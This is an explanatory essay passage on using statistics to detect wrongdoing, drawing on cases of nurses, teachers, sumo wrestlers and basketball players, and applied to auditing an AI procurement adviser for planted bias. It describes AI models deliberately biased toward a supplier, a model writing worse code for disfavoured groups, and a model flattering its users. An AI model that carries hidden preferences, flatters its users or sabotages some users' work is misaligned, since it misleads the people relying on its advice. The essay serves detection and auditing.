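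In 1988, prosecutors in Maryland tried the nurse Jane Bolding on charges of murdering patients with potassium chloride. She had been the primary nurse on duty for 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist testified that the probability of so many happening by chance was about one in 100 trillion. Nobody had seen her inject the drug, and the judge had excluded a confession obtained during a 23-hour interrogation. The judge acquitted her because the statistics showed that she was present but did not provide the "missing link" to a criminal act.

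If the calculation was right, a probability of one in 100 trillion would rule out luck, but not every innocent cause. A nurse might work with the sickest patients, or the hospital might have changed in ways nobody recorded. Green and colleagues also point out that very unlikely things happen when there are enough opportunities. Nobody concluded that the lotteries were fixed when a California couple won two in one day, at odds one estimate put at 26 trillion to one.

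Suspicion can also distort the data. Richard Gill, a co-author of the guidance, told Leiden University (2023) that investigators with only a suspicious cluster may assume there is a murderer and focus on evidence that fits. Gill had campaigned for Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse sentenced to life in prison and declared innocent by a court in 2010. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) begins its account of that case with three two-by-two tables, whose reliability depends on decisions about what to count in them.

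The supplier's log depends on similar decisions. Suppose 10 of the 100 deliveries are borderline, perhaps because the lorry arrived on time but the paperwork came a day later. A clerk with no suspicions might count five as late, while a clerk who thinks the adviser is protecting this supplier might count all ten. That difference would move the average error by five points, as much as the sabotage would.

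Green and colleagues recommend blinding, or temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some investigators. The manufacturer could have someone classify every delivery without seeing the supplier's name or the adviser's forecast.

### Teachers who changed test answers

An audit of test scores in Chicago avoided many of these problems by collecting new evidence. The school district used a standardised test to decide which pupils had to attend summer school and which schools to put on probation, so some teachers had a reason to alter their pupils' answer sheets. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year. This is a far higher prior than 1 in 1,000. With a prior of 4 percent, 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, there would be a 40 percent chance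 that cheating had occurred in a flagged classroom.

They looked for large gains in scores together with odd patterns in the answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In an earlier version of the method, they also checked whether the gains vanished the following year.

The head of the school system then invited Jacob and Levitt to test the method on new results, as they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). In spring 2002, the schools retested 117 classrooms, 76 under suspicion and 41 as controls, three to four weeks after the original test. The retest used a different version of the test, and specially trained staff ran it and guarded the answer sheets. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale in this table.

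| Classrooms | Average change in reading score on the retest |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains (51) | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only (21) | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations (4) | −6.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | Small rise |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | −2.3 |

On the retest, the most suspicious classrooms lost more than a year's progress. Both control groups were needed to interpret that drop. Pupils knew the retest didn't count, so they might have made less effort, but the randomly chosen classrooms lost only 2.3 points. Unusually large gains also tend to shrink by chance on a second test, but the classrooms with large gains and normal answers kept theirs. The largest reading drop in any classroom in that second group was seven points, and more than 80 percent of the most suspicious classrooms dropped further.

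The maths results were less clear. Both groups with suspicious answers lost more than 10 points, compared with 3.3 for the classrooms with large gains and normal answers. On the retest, the most suspicious group still showed above-average progress since the previous year, which suggests the method had flagged some good teachers.

The retest showed that somebody had inflated the scores, but not who. In at least two schools, the pattern pointed to administrators. Even after the successful retest, the school system treated the statistics as grounds for an inquiry and opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

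### Sumo wrestlers who needed one more win

In professional sumo, each wrestler fights 15 bouts in a tournament. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn’t Everything*, noticed that the eighth win matters far more than any other. It moves a wrestler up about 11 places in the rankings, compared with about three for a typical win, and each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler with seven wins and seven losses therefore gains much more from winning the last bout than an opponent with eight wins gives up by losing it on purpose.

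The study covered more than 32,000 sumo bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. If wrestlers were evenly matched and bouts were independent, 19.6 percent of wrestlers would finish a 15-bout tournament with seven wins and 19.6 percent with eight. Instead, 12.2 percent finished with seven and 26.0 percent with eight. On the last day, wrestlers who needed an eighth win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. If rigging caused all of that excess, wrestlers fixed about half of those bouts.

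An honest wrestler might also fight harder when more is at stake. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked for patterns that rigging would produce and extra effort would not:

- Wrestlers who won the crucial bout did about 10 points worse than usual the next time they met the same opponent, as if they were returning a favour. Those who lost it showed no such dip.
- The excess wins disappeared in three tournaments held while the media were reporting allegations of match-fixing. They also disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize and had a reason of their own to win.
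- If wrestlers from two training stables did well against each other in other bouts of this kind, the one who needed the win was more likely to get it. Effort alone would not explain why both stables benefited.
- Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 colleagues as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the supposedly corrupt wrestlers met, the one who needed the win did 26 points better than usual. Bouts involving a clean wrestler showed no significant excess.

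Any one of these patterns might have another explanation, but extra effort can't easily explain them all.

Text messages confirmed match-fixing in 2011. Police found them on confiscated phones, and they implicated as many as 13 wrestlers, according to CBS News' *Sumo Tripped Up By Bout-fixing Scandal*. One wrestler reportedly described how he would attack and how he wanted his opponent to fall. The messages date from years after the bouts in the study, so they support its general conclusion but don't show who fixed the earlier bouts.

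### The dispute over point shaving

A similar argument about college basketball has fared much worse. Bookmakers set a point spread, the margin by which they expect the favourite to win. If the spread is 14, a bet on the favourite pays only if the team wins by more than 14 points. In point shaving, a bribed player on the favourite misses a few shots so that the team wins by, say, 10, and gamblers who bet against it collect.

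In a 2006 paper, the economist Justin Wolfers examined 44,120 games played between 1989 and 2005. He assumed that honest results fall evenly on either side of the spread, so a team favoured by 14 should win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. According to Sports Illustrated's *Shaving lather* (2006), all favourites together beat the spread 50.01 percent of the time, but those favoured by 12 points or more did so only 48.37 percent of the time. Those heavy favourites also just missed the spread unusually often. Wolfers estimated that about 500 games were suspect, or 6 percent of those with large spreads. That implies about 8,300 large-spread games, so the shortfall from 50 percent is about three standard errors and unlikely to be luck.

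Surveys of players also offer weak support for Wolfers's estimate. In the KSUT radio interview *Economist claims to have evidence of point shaving* (2006), Wolfers said the estimate looked similar to the results of surveys in which one or two percent of players admitted involvement. The support is weak because the surveys counted players who had ever taken part, while Wolfers counted games.

Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, looked for the same pattern in games where corruption was unlikely. Reutter (2006), in *No foul*, describes their two tests. In the first, they compared 4,350 games in which the spread widened before the start with 4,956 in which it narrowed or stayed the same. A fixed game might attract heavy betting against the favourite, which should narrow the spread. The results looked similar in both groups.

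Fixers might have placed bets too small to move the spread, so the second test used games between lesser teams, on which Las Vegas bookmakers took no bets. Bernhardt and Heston estimated a spread for each game from ratings of the teams' strength. Favourites again won by slightly less than the estimated spread more often than by slightly more, although there was no actual spread to bet on.

Their explanation was that a team with a small lead late in the game holds on to the ball, which makes a win more likely but keeps the margin small. Gregory (2018), in *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments?*, modeled teams that care only about winning, estimated the model from the first halves of real games, and simulated the second halves. The simulated games contained no point shaving, but Wolfers's test still detected it, at a rate statistically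 indistinguishable from the original estimate.

The dispute isn't entirely one-sided. *Failing to Cover* reports that results cluster on both sides of where they should fall without corruption. That pattern would fit point shaving by favourites and by underdogs who lose by too much. Wolfers had also called the original evidence only "prima facie".

Point shaving does happen. In January 2026, US prosecutors charged 26 people over an alleged scheme involving more than 39 college players and 29 games (Department of Justice, *26 People Charged in Alleged Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*). One of the alleged leaders has since admitted bribery and fraud (Department of Justice, *Jalen Smith pleads guilty*). But the fixers generally bribed players on underdogs, while Wolfers studied mainly strong favourites. A test can be wrong about the games it flags even when real corruption exists elsewhere.

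The sumo and basketball studies both started from a motive and found a large anomaly. The sumo researchers then showed that the anomaly disappeared when the motive was weaker, but the basketball anomaly persisted where there was no betting.

### Innocent causes of a biased AI adviser

An auditor needs to consider at least four innocent explanations before accusing anyone of sabotage. The checks in the table can make an explanation more or less likely, but no check is decisive.

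| Possible cause | How it could favour the supplier | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learned from articles that praised the supplier and missed its recent problems. | Add recent news to the prompt and see whether the bias shrinks. |
| Cautious safety training | The model avoids damaging statements about named companies, so it understates their risks. | Look for the same bias towards other named companies with poor records. |
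| Flattery of the user | The buyers like this supplier, and the model tells them what they seem to want to hear. | Repeat the questions in neutral language. |
| A model update | A new version is less well calibrated for this type of shipment. | See whether similar suppliers' forecasts changed on the same date. |

The first check worked for the ChatGPT forecasts of Chinese shares, where adding Chinese news removed the gap. But the checks can mislead, because a saboteur could install a bias through an update, and a model with a planted preference might give honest answers when recent news makes the truth obvious.

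The results of the DeepSeek code study may have been unintended, even though they look like a Chinese developer sabotaging the Chinese government's opponents. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to determine the cause, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model specifically to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line. CrowdStrike suggests that the model could then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and responded to them with generally worse work. It compares this to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training unexpectedly makes a model behave badly in other areas.

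The model's broken code and open refusals fit that explanation better than sabotage, because a customer would quickly notice both. A competent saboteur would deliver working code with a hidden flaw. CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A company that trained its own model on those answers might therefore inherit a bias without knowing it.

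The political training in this explanation was deliberate, even if its effect on code was not. An auditor should therefore state the accusation exactly, because "the developer made the model favour the party" and "the developer made the model write insecure code for Uyghurs" are different claims that need different evidence.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

A link between the anomaly and someone's interest is useful evidence of sabotage if it is specific. The earlier paired prompts, one with the contract still open and one with it already signed, can reveal such a link, because an unintended bias is unlikely to depend on whether the contract has been signed.

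We can calculate the effect of such evidence using odds. In the earlier table, the stricter test flagged 80 saboteurs and about 4,005 honest advisers, so the odds that a flagged adviser is a saboteur are about 1 to 50. Suppose half of the saboteurs shade their advice only when the manufacturer can still switch, and 2 percent of the honest advisers show the same pattern. Finding that pattern multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.02 = 25, which raises them to 1 to 2. A second, independent finding that is 20 times as likely under sabotage would raise them to 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. These figures are illustrative, and the multiplication is valid only if the two findings don't share an innocent cause. For instance, safety training that discourages disruptive recommendations could produce several suspicious patterns at once.

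The auditor can also test a prediction on new records. Before collecting them, the auditor should write down the supplier, the direction and rough size of the bias, and the conditions under which it should disappear, then give a copy to an outsider. As with Chicago's control groups, the auditor could test the suspected supplier alongside some suppliers chosen at random and some whose favourable forecasts had turned out to be justified. If the bias shrinks equally for all of them, chance probably exaggerated the original finding. A successful prediction confirms the pattern, but an honest bias can be just as predictable, so the conditions under which the bias disappears matter more than its size.

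Inspecting the training data comes closest to showing how a bias got there. An investigator could look for invented delivery records or repeated examples that rate this supplier as low-risk, and check who added them and when. Retraining a small model without those examples would test whether they cause the bias. However, the bias could also come from the supplier's ordinary advertising, which might have entered the data through the web without anyone targeting the model. Clean training data would not rule out sabotage by the vendor, because someone could have put the preference in the system prompt.

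The vendor controls most of this evidence, so a customer may need its cooperation or a court order to get it. A finding of sabotage also has to identify who intended the bias. A rogue employee, a bribed contractor or the vendor's management could each plant the same bias, and the output record would look identical. Messages and payments can show who was responsible, as the messages on wrestlers' phones did in the sumo case.

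### Acting without proof of intent

A customer doesn't always need to know the cause. If the adviser keeps the manufacturer ordering from an unreliable supplier, the late parts cost the same whether the bias was deliberate or accidental. A customer who waits for proof of intent could suffer years of avoidable losses.

The Harold Shipman case is a strong argument for acting early. A British court convicted Shipman, a family doctor, in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, and investigators suspected many more. The Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022) reports that statisticians argued better monitoring of deaths could have saved some of those lives. Such monitoring would be useful even if it only made someone look into an unusual number of deaths, without proving murder.

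A flag can justify getting a second opinion without justifying an accusation of sabotage. Under the table's assumptions, an adviser flagged at the 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 46 percent chance of being biased and a 0.9 percent chance of being a saboteur. If a second opinion on this supplier's orders costs $2,000 a year and would prevent the $20,000 a year that a real bias costs, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a bias is above 10 percent, as it is here. An accusation of sabotage would almost certainly be false.

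The manufacturer could also stop using the adviser for this supplier, or replace it altogether if the bias persists. CrowdStrike's advice also applies whatever the cause. It tells companies to test an AI agent thoroughly in the setting where they will use it, because generic benchmarks are not enough.

The cause still affects which remedy will work. Adding five points to every forecast for this supplier corrects a stable, unintentional bias, but a saboteur who learns of the correction can skew the forecasts by ten points instead, or move to a supplier nobody is checking. If sabotage is a realistic possibility, the manufacturer should save the log and its test results before telling the vendor, and treat the adviser's other recommendations with more caution.

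Legal or public accusations need a much higher standard of proof. If the prior probability of sabotage is 1 in 1,000, the evidence must be about 1,000 times as likely under sabotage as under all the honest explanations combined before sabotage is more likely than not. Reaching 95 percent requires a ratio of about 19,000. A forecast-error test cannot produce a ratio that high by itself, however small its p-value, because an honest bias of the same size would cause the same errors.
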